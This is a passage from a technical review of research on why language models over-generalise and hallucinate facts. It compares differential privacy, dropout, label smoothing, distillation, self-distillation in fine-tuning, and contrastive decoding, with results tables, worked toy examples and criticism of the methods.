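*Perplexity*, a common measure of language models, did not reflect the fact that the private model was less factual on average than the non-private one. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better, and on many science topics the private model had the lower perplexity. The measure counts every token in an article, but only a few of them carry the facts.

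Privacy in pre-training had a larger effect. VaultGemma is a model from Google that used differential privacy throughout pre-training, with $\varepsilon = 2$. Ramesh and colleagues compared its factual scores with those of other models:

| Model | Parameters | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
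| VaultGemma (private) | 1 billion | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

On science, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, which came out in 2019, before the articles existed. Neither of the newer models is a perfect control, because Gemma 2 shares VaultGemma's training data mixture but is twice its size, and Gemma 3 is the same size but was trained on different data. VaultGemma also performs only about as well as GPT-2 XL on standard benchmarks, so its factual errors are part of a wider loss of capability.

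Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, to find out how often a fact must recur before the model learns it. They repeated each fact between 1 and 60 times in every pass through the data, for 15 passes. Without noise, the pre-trained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With the least noise they tried, it needed 7 or 30 appearances per pass (the paper gives both figures). At $\varepsilon = 30$ it needed 60 per pass, and at $\varepsilon = 13$ or below it learned nothing, even from 900 appearances in total. A version that started from random parameters did worse than the pre-trained one.

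The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, and its thresholds will not carry over to other training sets, because the same budget usually requires less noise when there is more data. But it shows that a constraint can prevent a model from learning a rare fact at all, not just slow the learning. None of these tests varied how common a rival fact was, so they are evidence about learning rare facts and not directly about overshadowing.

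### Dropout

*Dropout* switches off a random share of a network's internal values at each training step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. This could reduce hallucination by helping the model recall a fact more reliably under different wordings, or increase it by causing the model to store several separate versions of the fact that disagree.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters for a single pass over the training text. Models trained without dropout predicted text better, scored higher on tests of grammar and reading comprehension, and were marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than using none.

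Liu and colleagues tried to replace facts in the trained models, though they did not measure hallucination. One editing method worked better on models trained without dropout, while another worked equally well with or without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit may miss some of them. If so, dropout would also use up memory that could hold other facts, a disadvantage for a model already short of room. In any case, dropout reduced general capability in these experiments, and developers of recent large models seldom report using it.

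### Label smoothing

In ordinary training, the target is a probability of 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. *Label smoothing* moves a small share $\beta$ of that probability to an even spread over all $K$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$\text{target for token } k = (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[k \text{ is correct}] + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the target is about 0.9 for the correct token and one in a million for each of the others. Giving the correct token a probability above 0.9 then increases the loss.

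This helps with a known side effect of fine-tuning, which often makes models overconfident. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned several models to follow instructions, with and without smoothing. They measured the *expected calibration error*, which sorts answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. These are their results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after fine-tuning on one of three datasets:

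| Model | Calibration error without → with smoothing | Accuracy without → with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.096 → 0.028 | 60.0% → 60.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.050 → 0.012 | 65.1% → 64.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.341 → 0.020 | 53.3% → 53.1% |

Accuracy also changed little on tests of common sense and school science. Smoothing helped less in small models with large vocabularies. These models have difficulty concentrating probability on one token, so they have less overconfidence to correct.

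In a follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models on one benchmark in 29 languages and another in 42, including languages that are rare in training data. Fine-tuning made the models more confident, but not more accurate, even in languages absent from the fine-tuning data, such as Yoruba. Smoothing removed much of this false confidence with almost no loss of accuracy, though heavy smoothing could make the models less accurate.

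However, if accuracy stays the same, the model gives just as many wrong answers. In the toy model, smoothing with $\beta = 0.1$ over the two answers would change the probabilities on the rare question from 0.69 and 0.31 to about 0.67 and 0.33, and the model would still answer A. Better calibration reduces hallucination only if the model, or the software around it, declines to answer when confidence is low.

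Smoothing may even make it harder to use a model's confidence to decide which answers to reject. A model that was 60% confident in every answer, and right 60% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for this purpose. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found that smoothing pushes models in this direction by lowering confidence more on answers that are likely to be right than on those likely to be wrong. When they required an error rate of at most 1% on an image-recognition benchmark, models trained with smoothing had to reject nearly every image. Rescaling the models' scores after training largely fixed the problem. Most of these tests used images, and the tests on text were small, so a developer should check the effect on a language model before combining smoothing with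 abstention.

### Learning from a larger model's probabilities

Label smoothing treats all wrong tokens alike. *Knowledge distillation* instead trains a model, the "student", partly on the probabilities that a usually larger "teacher" gives to each possible next token. After "The student did well in", the teacher might divide its probability among several school subjects. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{correct token}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

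where $\alpha$ sets the teacher's influence.

Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, reported that this reduces hallucination. They fine-tuned three students on general instructions and then had them summarise news articles. They counted only statements that the article did not support, which is narrower than hallucination as a whole. One measure used a separate model to check whether the article supported the summary. Another estimated factuality from how much attention the student paid to the article as it wrote. These are the scores on short BBC summaries with ordinary fine-tuning and with the strongest distillation for each student (higher is better):

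| Student | Support from the article | Attention-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73.8 → 76.2 | 91.2 → 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2 → 80.9 | 59.1 → 59.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.0 → 77.6 | 71.6 → 73.6 |

The gains are small, and the two measures give conflicting results for Llama 2. On a second set of news articles, support rose by at most 1.4 points, while the attention-based score fell for both Llama models. Scores on general benchmarks rose or fell by about three points at most. For Llama 3.1, the setting that most improved support also lowered scores on two of the four benchmarks by about a point.

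One example, which resembles over-generalisation, used an article about a rugby player joining the club Sale Sharks. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen left out the news and wrote about the club's history, stadium and colours. The distilled version summarised the article but added that the contract was for two years, which was not in the article. Nguyen and colleagues call this a minor refinement, although by their own definition it is a hallucination.

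It is also unclear whether the smoother probabilities caused the improvement. The teachers were larger than the students, so the students may have benefited from the teachers' greater ability instead. Using a teacher of the same size and quality as the student would be a fairer test.

If the teacher over-generalises too, distillation could pass on the error. Suppose the correct answer to the rare question is B, but the teacher gives A a probability of 0.69, as in the toy model. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss is lowest when the student gives B a probability of 0.65, so it still answers correctly. With $\alpha = 10$, which Nguyen and colleagues used for Llama 2, this probability falls to 0.37 and the student learns to answer A.

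## Can a model learn new facts in fine-tuning without losing old ones?

Teaching a model a rare fact it gets wrong takes the least compute with fine-tuning, but the model then starts to give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. In small models that answer short questions, penalising changes to the output prevents most of this loss. The evidence is weaker on whether models trained this way stay useful for other tasks.

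### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

To measure the damage, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first had to find out which facts their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, had learned in pre-training. They put each question to the model in ten different prompts, each with four other questions and answers as examples. For each prompt they recorded the most probable answer and 16 random draws, then sorted the facts into four categories:

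| Category | Most probable answer | Random draws | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
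| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

When asked for the capital of Toledo District, a district of Belize, the model sometimes answered Belmopan, the capital of the whole country. This looks like over-generalisation. If the model always made this kind of error on a fact, the fact would count as unknown even if the model had stored it.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. When half the examples were unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% after the best number of passes through the data (usually five to ten) and 38.8% after 50, by which time the model had memorised the whole set. A simple formula described the damage well:

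$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the training set. For a training set that is half known and half unknown, the calculated drop from learning all the unknown examples is therefore about 4 points, close to the observed drop. Performance also fell, though by less, on kinds of question that were not in the training set.

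This suggests stopping training early or removing the unknown examples beforehand. Both keep the model from learning the new facts, so they suit a developer who only wants to teach a format. If the developer can choose the examples, "maybe known" facts work better than "highly known" ones. Training on them gave 43.6% accuracy, against 40.5%, because the model got better at recalling facts it was unsure of.

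### Penalising changes to the output

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to teach a model new facts without losing old ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as the country a place is in or the language of a written work. They kept other highly known facts out of training to test what the model lost. They defined a hallucination as an incorrect answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This is narrower than the usual definition because it excludes wrong answers about facts the model never knew.

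The model learned the question format in the first pass or two over the training data, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. That accuracy fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. A model trained only on known facts ended at 96%, so the new facts caused the drop, rather than fine-tuning itself.

Their remedy is *self-distillation*, which adds a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the same model. They trained the model for one pass on known facts alone, saved a copy as the "teacher", and continued training on all the facts with the loss

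$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{KL}\Big(\text{softmax}(z^{\text{teacher}}_{j}/\tau)\,\Big\|\,\text{softmax}(z_{j}/\tau)\Big)\right]$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the correct next token.
- $z_j$ and $z^{\text{teacher}}_j$ are the scores that the model and the frozen teacher give to every possible token at position $j$, and $n$ is the number of positions.
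- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In this order, it is large when the model gives a low probability to something the teacher considered likely.
- $\tau$ is a temperature. The value used, 0.5, concentrates the comparison on the teacher's most likely tokens. The factor $\tau^2$ adjusts the size of the penalty for the temperature.
- $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and was 1.

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. With this loss, accuracy on the held-out facts ended at 91%, about 2 points below its peak. The model answered correctly on 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% after standard fine-tuning.

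The model can learn new facts even though the penalty also pulls it towards the teacher's wrong answers. Suppose there are two possible one-token answers and the teacher gives the wrong one a probability of 1. With these settings, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives the new answer a probability of 0.63, so software that picks the most probable answer will output the new one. But the model should be less confident about its new facts than after standard fine-tuning, which could matter if the software samples answers or rejects uncertain ones.

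Two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, gave similar results. Their accuracy on held-out facts was 85–86% after standard fine-tuning and about 95% after fine-tuning with self-distillation.

Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on "maybe known" facts fell from 64% to 43% after standard fine-tuning, but only to 58% with self-distillation. Standard fine-tuning, however, left accuracy on "weakly known" facts at about 14%, close to where it began, while training only on highly known facts cut it to 4–5%. Removing everything unfamiliar from the training data may therefore suppress a model's weakest knowledge, which is likely to include many rare facts.

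Kaplan and colleagues tested the model on the new facts with the same questions they had used in training. Their figures show that the model could repeat the facts, which is easier than using them in a new context.

### Freezing parameters and penalising their movement

A developer who does not need the new facts can freeze part of the model. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, whereas *feed-forward layers* process each position separately and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues trained one type at a time, with these results for the smallest model:

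| Parameters trained | New facts | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. This did not work in the two larger models, which kept their old facts only when Kaplan and colleagues trained just one of the matrices that make up attention.

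Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the fewer new facts a model learns, the more old ones it keeps, regardless of which parameters it uses to learn them. Their detailed results don't fully fit this pattern. Training one attention matrix taught the model 0.6% of the new facts and left held-out accuracy at 90.1%, while training one feed-forward matrix taught it 8.6% and left accuracy at 91.8%. The attention-trained model had also learned the format less well, which probably explains its lower accuracy.

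Another approach is to train all the parameters but limit how far they move. The next table gives each method at its best setting:

| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from a saved copy's parameters | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
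| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

*Elastic weight consolidation* penalises changes to parameters more heavily if they matter to old knowledge. It normally estimates their importance from the original training data, which Kaplan and colleagues did not have, so they used a sample of known facts. The method might do better with the original data. A stronger penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts. None of the weight-based methods came close to self-distillation's held-out accuracy while still letting the model learn nearly all the new facts.

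### Does the model stay useful?

Few developers fine-tune a chatbot on 16,000 trivia questions, so Kaplan and colleagues ran a more realistic test by fine-tuning the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. They measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, in which a larger model judges whether each answer is better than a reference answer.

| Model | AlpacaEval score | Held-out known facts at the end |
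|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Self-distillation did not measurably reduce the model's usefulness, and training only the attention layers reduced it slightly. But the test used just 200 instructions, and the same untrained model's score varied by 2 points between runs, so self-distillation's 1.8-point advantage is weak evidence of a real difference. The factual test had only 229 questions, and the scores for self-distillation and standard fine-tuning differed by 13 questions. The standard model had also reached 86.9% after three of its five training passes, higher than either alternative at the end, so early stopping might have worked just as well here.

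A larger study, *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026), found heavy losses that a test like this could miss. It taught three chat models of about 4 billion parameters new facts from technical documents or biomedical articles. Standard fine-tuning lowered the models' scores by an average of 35 points across four tests of instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and programming. Scores on MMLU, based on the probability of each multiple-choice option, barely changed. The models had learned to answer briefly. Asked for a letter urging a friend to vote, one wrote a single sentence.

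Shi and colleagues then tried a penalty much like self-distillation in three places, averaging the results over five tests, including MMLU:

| Where the penalty applied | Average loss on general tests | Gain on questions about new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (standard fine-tuning) | 28.1 points | 15.2 points |
| Answers about the new facts | 20.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Text the model generated without a prompt | 9.2 points | 15.6 points |
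| The model's own answers to general instructions | 2.4 points | 15.5 points |

LoRA halved the loss to 13.7 points, but the model gained only 5.1 points on the new facts.

The penalty mainly protects the kind of text it covers. In the Alpaca test, it covered general instructions, which would explain why the model stayed useful. In the experiment with 16,000 facts, it covered only short factual answers, and that model may well have become worse at writing letters. The comparison isn't exact, because Shi and colleagues used a weaker penalty and a teacher with no fine-tuning on the task. Still, adding the model's own answers to about 10,000 general instructions seems an easy precaution. Shi and colleagues tested existing knowledge only with MMLU, so it is not yet known whether these answers also protect rare facts.

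### City-like names and random identifiers

Learning new facts might damage a model's old ones because the model runs out of room, or because fine-tuning teaches it to answer whether or not it knows the answer. If either explanation is right, the names in the new facts should not matter much. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by inventing places and assigning them to real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions were otherwise identical, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

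Fine-tuning on a million new facts reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points when the facts used city-like names, and by about 4 points when they used random identifiers. Giving the invented places invented countries made almost no difference. Both sets contained the same number of unfamiliar facts, so neither a simple lack of storage capacity nor a general habit of answering can explain the difference between names and identifiers.

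They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a city-like name with random characters. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities, then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Loss on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
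| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The model's representations of real places also shifted by about 5% while it learned the format, whichever names it was trained on. The shift then stayed at that level if the new names were random, but grew to 11% if they were city-like. Self-distillation kept the shift near 5% even with the city-like names.

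### Facts that share a memory

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with an *associative memory*, which stores pairs of subjects and answers in a single table of numbers. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a list of numbers $k_x$ called its key, and each answer $y$, such as Italy, has a list $u_y$. The memory $W$ is the sum of the stored pairs, and the model gives the answer with the highest score:

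$$W = \sum_{x} u_{\text{answer}(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad \text{score}(y \mid x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

If all keys were at right angles to one another, each subject would retrieve only its own answer. Keys of similar subjects overlap, so each also retrieves a little of the others' answers. When training adds a new subject $j$ with answer $a_j$, the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ changes by

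$$\underbrace{\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle}_{\text{push towards or away from } y} \times \underbrace{\langle k_j, k_h\rangle}_{\text{overlap of the subjects}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of the answers' lists, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Suppose that Italy leads Greece by 2 when the question is about Milan, and that each new place in Greece raises Greece's score by the overlap alone. With an overlap of 0.7, three such places are enough to make the model put Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.05, it takes more than 40.

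In the experiment, the new places were spread evenly over many countries, so the pushes partly cancelled. What remains is a random disturbance that grows with the number of new facts. For an old fact $h$, the result is roughly

$$\Pr(\text{forget } h) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = M \times \text{mean squared overlap}$$

Here $m_h$ is the lead of the right answer, $M$ is the number of new facts, $d$ is the length of the keys, and $g$ is a decreasing function. A smaller lead makes forgetting more likely, which is consistent with the greater losses among "maybe known" facts.

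The formula also suggests why penalties on the parameters do so little. They limit the total size of an update, which is the same whether or not the new subject resembles Milan. The output penalty limits changes in the scores of likely answers, which is where the disturbance appears. Milan is not in the training set, but similar cities are, and an update that disturbs Milan's answer would usually disturb theirs too. In a further test, self-distillation worked about as well when it compared only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, but it had no effect with 76 random tokens.

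The account fits less well when both the names and the number of facts vary. If we use the measured similarities as the overlaps, $S_h$ is at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers and at most 10,000 for 10,000 city-like names. The identifiers should then cause the larger loss, but they caused a loss of about 4 points and the names caused one of 10. The formula would give the right order only if the effective overlap of the identifiers were less than a tenth of that of the names. This is possible, because much of the measured similarity may be common to all representations and have no effect on the answer. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and it needs a better measure of overlap before anyone can use it to predict losses.

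### New facts that override old ones

This interference resembles over-generalisation, because in both the model treats two similar questions too much alike and answers one with the answer to the other. But in knowledge overshadowing, the model gives the more frequent answer. Kaplan and colleagues spread the new places evenly over countries, so no country was more frequent than the others, and real cities are surely more common in pre-training text than Bergadena. Here the newer facts override the older ones, and balancing the answers does not prevent it.

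Fine-tuning on a single text can make a model wrong about unrelated things. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on an odd passage that linked joy with the colour vermilion, repeating it over 20 to 40 training steps. Afterwards a model also used "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water. The less probable the key word was in its passage before training, the more it spread to other contexts, with little effect when the probability was above about 1 in 1,000. Expanding the passage to make the word more probable, or discarding the largest parameter changes, reduced the spread by 50–95% while the models still learned the text. Teaching exceptions to correct over-generalisation could cause the same kind of spread, because a model that over-generalises gives those exceptions a low probability.

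A fact that a model can no longer recall after fine-tuning may still be in its weights. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, training it on repeated statements of each. By the end, it answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. For facts on which it failed every question, 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a later fact. Yet the statement of a lost fact typically kept about two-thirds of the log-probability it had gained in training. This is close to what "overshadowing" was meant to describe. However, O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the lost answers could be recovered.

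### Known facts and new wordings in the training data

The damage also depends on what else is in the training set. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They trained a model on the biographies of 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of those people. When they replaced all the questions about one attribute with questions about unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the known people left out of fine-tuning. For birth years, it fell from 55% to 25%. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at most about 3 percentage points.

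If some known examples of the attribute remained, the harm grew slowly at first as the share of unknown ones rose, but if none remained, even a few unknown examples did severe damage. The overall share of new facts is therefore a poor guide to the risk. A developer who adds a small batch of new facts should include known facts of the same kind. The problem also affects larger models. Qwen2.5-32B lost about three-quarters of its accuracy on the replaced attribute.

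Dang and colleagues found that models trained on unknown facts paid less attention to the person's name in the question, much as if the toy model's weight on the shared words had risen. A penalty on changes in the attention layers' output reduced the errors, which suggests that the shift in attention helps to cause them. They also tested how the errors spread to reworded tasks:

| Test task, compared with the task that had unknown facts | Shared tokens | Loss of accuracy |
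|---|---|---|
| Same task | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Errors spread far more through shared wording than through shared meaning. But shared wording cannot be enough by itself, because Kaplan and colleagues asked the same question about random identifiers and real cities and saw little damage. In Dang and colleagues' study, the known and unknown people had the same style of name. The two results are consistent if errors spread mainly when both the question and the name look familiar.

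The order of the examples also affects how well a model retains old facts. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts first and then on known ones, which made up 5–20% of the data. This preserved old facts better than shuffling the same examples together, and at 20% the model did nearly as well as one trained only on known facts. It helped even with attributes that the final examples did not cover. However, they judged the method by accuracy on old facts, and ending with known facts might override the new ones.

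O'Neill and colleagues improved retention by teaching each fact through 24 different examples, such as paraphrases, questions and consequences. The model then answered 46% of questions about earlier facts correctly, compared with 1% after training on repeated statements. The gain came from how they taught the later facts, with no clear effect from how they had taught the earlier ones. Training on repeated statements also changed the parameters more, which may explain part of the gap.

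After only twenty new facts, the model got more than half of the questions about earlier facts wrong, even with varied examples, and its score on 100 general questions fell from 81% to 62%. Kaplan and colleagues taught thousands of facts, but in a single run, so their 2-point loss may not hold for a model that developers update repeatedly.

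## Can an over-generalised answer be corrected while the model is running?

Fine-tuning can teach a model a rare fact, but the same update can disturb facts the model already had. Correction at run time avoids this by leaving the parameters unchanged. The software either adjusts the model's predictions before picking a word, or changes the values the model computes along the way. The two methods designed for knowledge overshadowing adjust the predictions. In small models they produced more correct answers, though many were still wrong. They can also create errors, because the correction ignores how common each answer is.

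### Subtracting the influence of the shared words

Zhang and colleagues introduced *self-contrastive decoding* in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues followed it in 2025 with a revised version called CoDA (Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge). Both are forms of *contrastive decoding*, which chooses the next word by comparing two probability distributions, so that what both share counts for less. Take the request for a famous African researcher in machine learning, which a Qwen model answered with Yoshua Bengio. The software works in four steps:

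1. It removes one token from the prompt, such as "African", and runs the model on both versions.
2. It compares the two sets of next-token probabilities to judge whether the model ignored the missing word.
3. If the model seems to have used the word properly, it restores that word and tries removing another.
4. Once it finds an ignored word, it subtracts the log-probabilities for the shortened prompt from those for the full prompt, and picks the token with the highest result.

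With $X$ for the shared words and $b$ for the word that should change the answer, each candidate $y$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid X, b) - \log p(y \mid X)$$

In the toy model, A is the common answer, B is correct, and common examples outnumber rare ones by 100 to 1. Without the distinguishing word, the model gives A a probability of 0.99 and B 0.0099. These are the scores for three weights on the shared words:

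| Weight on the shared words | p(A) with the full prompt | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.7 | 0.69 | −0.36 | 3.43 |
| w = 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.69 |
| w = 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

At $w = 0.7$ the model gives A more than twice the probability of B, but the distinguishing word has raised B's probability 31-fold and slightly lowered A's, so contrastive decoding chooses B by a wide margin. It chooses B at any weight below 1, but at $w = 1$ the two distributions are identical and there is no difference to amplify. Contrastive decoding can therefore strengthen a weak influence, but it cannot recover a fact the model never stored or amplify a word that has no effect.

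In this example, the software still picks A for the common question, because A scores 0.003 and B scores −0.36 when the word $a$ is in the prompt.

### When the subtraction causes errors

The calculation works badly if the missing word was irrelevant. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France and adds "please". Paris has a probability of 0.95 with or without "please", so it scores 0. A nonsense token might have a probability of 0.00002 with the word and 0.00001 without it. This difference is meaningless, but it gives the token a score of 0.69, so the model outputs it instead of Paris.

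Both methods therefore use a *plausibility cut-off*. CoDA considers only tokens with at least 1% of the probability of the most likely one, which rules out the nonsense token. But if Lyon had a probability of 0.012 with "please" and 0.010 without it, it would pass the cut-off and score 0.18, higher than Paris. If the software picks the wrong word to remove, the correction may replace a good answer with a bad one.

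A more basic problem remains even when the word is relevant. By Bayes' rule, the score is equal to

$$\log p(b \mid X, y) - \log p(b \mid X)$$

The second term is the same for every answer, so the method ranks answers by how probable each one makes the word $b$, regardless of how common the answer itself is.

That does no harm when the word determines the answer, as "female" does in a request for female scientists. But suppose illness A is 100 times as common as illness B, and a test result is ten times as likely with B. Among patients with that result, ten have A for every one who has B. A model that weighs the evidence correctly gives A a probability of 0.91. After the subtraction, A scores −0.09 and B scores 2.22, so the software picks B and is wrong for ten of every eleven such patients.

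The two distributions alone cannot reveal this mistake, because a model that gives too little weight to a decisive word can produce exactly the same probabilities as one that gives the right weight to weak evidence. Balancing the training data had a similar drawback, since it removed the base rate from what the model learned. Here the model still has the base rate, but the software removes it from the answer.

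The cut-off also causes a problem at high imbalance ratios, because a rare answer may be plausible with the full prompt but fall below the cut-off once the word is removed. Zhang and colleagues say that such a token "escapes" overshadowing. Its probability without the word is too small to use, so CoDA scores it by a separate rule. It takes the token's log-probability with the full prompt and subtracts the lowest log-probability that the model gives, with the shortened prompt, to any plausible token that the word made less likely.

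In the toy model, B is exactly at the cut-off when the ratio is 100:1. At 200:1, B escapes, and only A is left to supply the subtracted value. B then scores −1.19 and A scores −0.36, so the wrong answer has the higher score. This failure should be rarer with a full vocabulary, because the subtracted value would often come from a much less probable token, which would raise B's score. The 2024 rule gives escaping tokens a score of at least zero, and B would still score higher than A.

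### Finding the word that the model ignored

Both papers seem to have a sign the wrong way round in the step that detects an ignored word. CoDA's indicator is

$$\text{Indicator} = \sum_{y} \min\!\left(\log\frac{p(y \mid X, b)}{p(y \mid X)},\, 0\right) + \text{reward for escaping tokens}$$

The sum counts only tokens that are plausible with both prompts and become less probable when the word is present, so it is zero or negative. The reward is meant to show whether escape outweighs overshadowing, which implies that a positive total is a good sign. Yet Zhang and colleagues interpret a positive total as over-generalisation and a negative one as proper generalisation. Huang and colleagues adapted the measure by leaving out the reward and took the word with the most negative sum as the overshadowed one, which supports the opposite reading.

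The 2024 measure has a similar problem. It is meant to be zero for tokens that the word makes more probable, but the printed formula is positive for those tokens and zero for the others. The software used for either paper may well use the intended sign.

Even with the sign changed, the measure could not distinguish a word that the model wrongly ignores from one that it rightly ignores, such as "please". In the toy model, the sum is 0 if the model ignores the word completely, −0.36 at $w = 0.7$ and −2.3 at $w = 0.1$, so a more negative value means that the word had more influence. Both kinds of ignored word therefore give values near zero, and telling them apart requires knowing whether the word ought to matter. The measure can find words that have some influence, which subtraction can then amplify. This may be why the method improves answers despite the confusion over signs.

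Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested detection separately and reported F1 scores from 42% to 84%. An F1 score combines the share of hallucinations the detector catches with the share of its warnings that are right. On a set of questions called Celebrity, Llama-2-7B had a hallucination rate of 82.7% and the detector scored 73.8%. If the test contained only questions of that kind, a detector that flagged every answer would score about 90%.

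In results reported in 2025, CoDA's detector predicted whether and how a model would hallucinate with 18–53% accuracy, depending on the task. Asking the model whether it was confident in the answer it was about to give was at most 5.3% accurate. The detector is clearly better, but it still misses many hallucinations.

### How many errors does the correction remove?

In 2024, self-contrastive decoding lowered the hallucination rate by between 11.2% and 39.4% of its original value. These are the rates in per cent, before and after correction:

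| Model and task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, random tokens | 56.3 → 38.5 | 82.0 → 69.2 | 89.5 → 76.4 | 96.1 → 82.6 |
| Phi-2, random tokens | 37.6 → 24.8 | 40.1 → 27.7 | 47.2 → 35.4 | 47.8 → 40.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, event times | 45.7 → 32.3 | 50.4 → 31.4 | 58.8 → 36.6 | 70.5 → 52.4 |
| Phi-2, event times | 23.1 → 14.0 | 37.5 → 25.5 | 42.8 → 29.6 | 50.1 → 37.4 |

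On random tokens, the relative benefit shrinks as the imbalance grows. For Llama-2-7B it falls from 32% at 10:1 to 14% at 100:1, with most of the drop between 10:1 and 25:1. On event times, the benefit does not decline steadily, and for Llama-2-7B it is largest at 25:1 and 50:1. The smallest benefit overall, 11.2%, was for Llama-2-13B, the largest model compared, on the Celebrity questions.

These rates count only the dominant answer, so they show that the method suppresses it, but not how often the method finds the rare answer.

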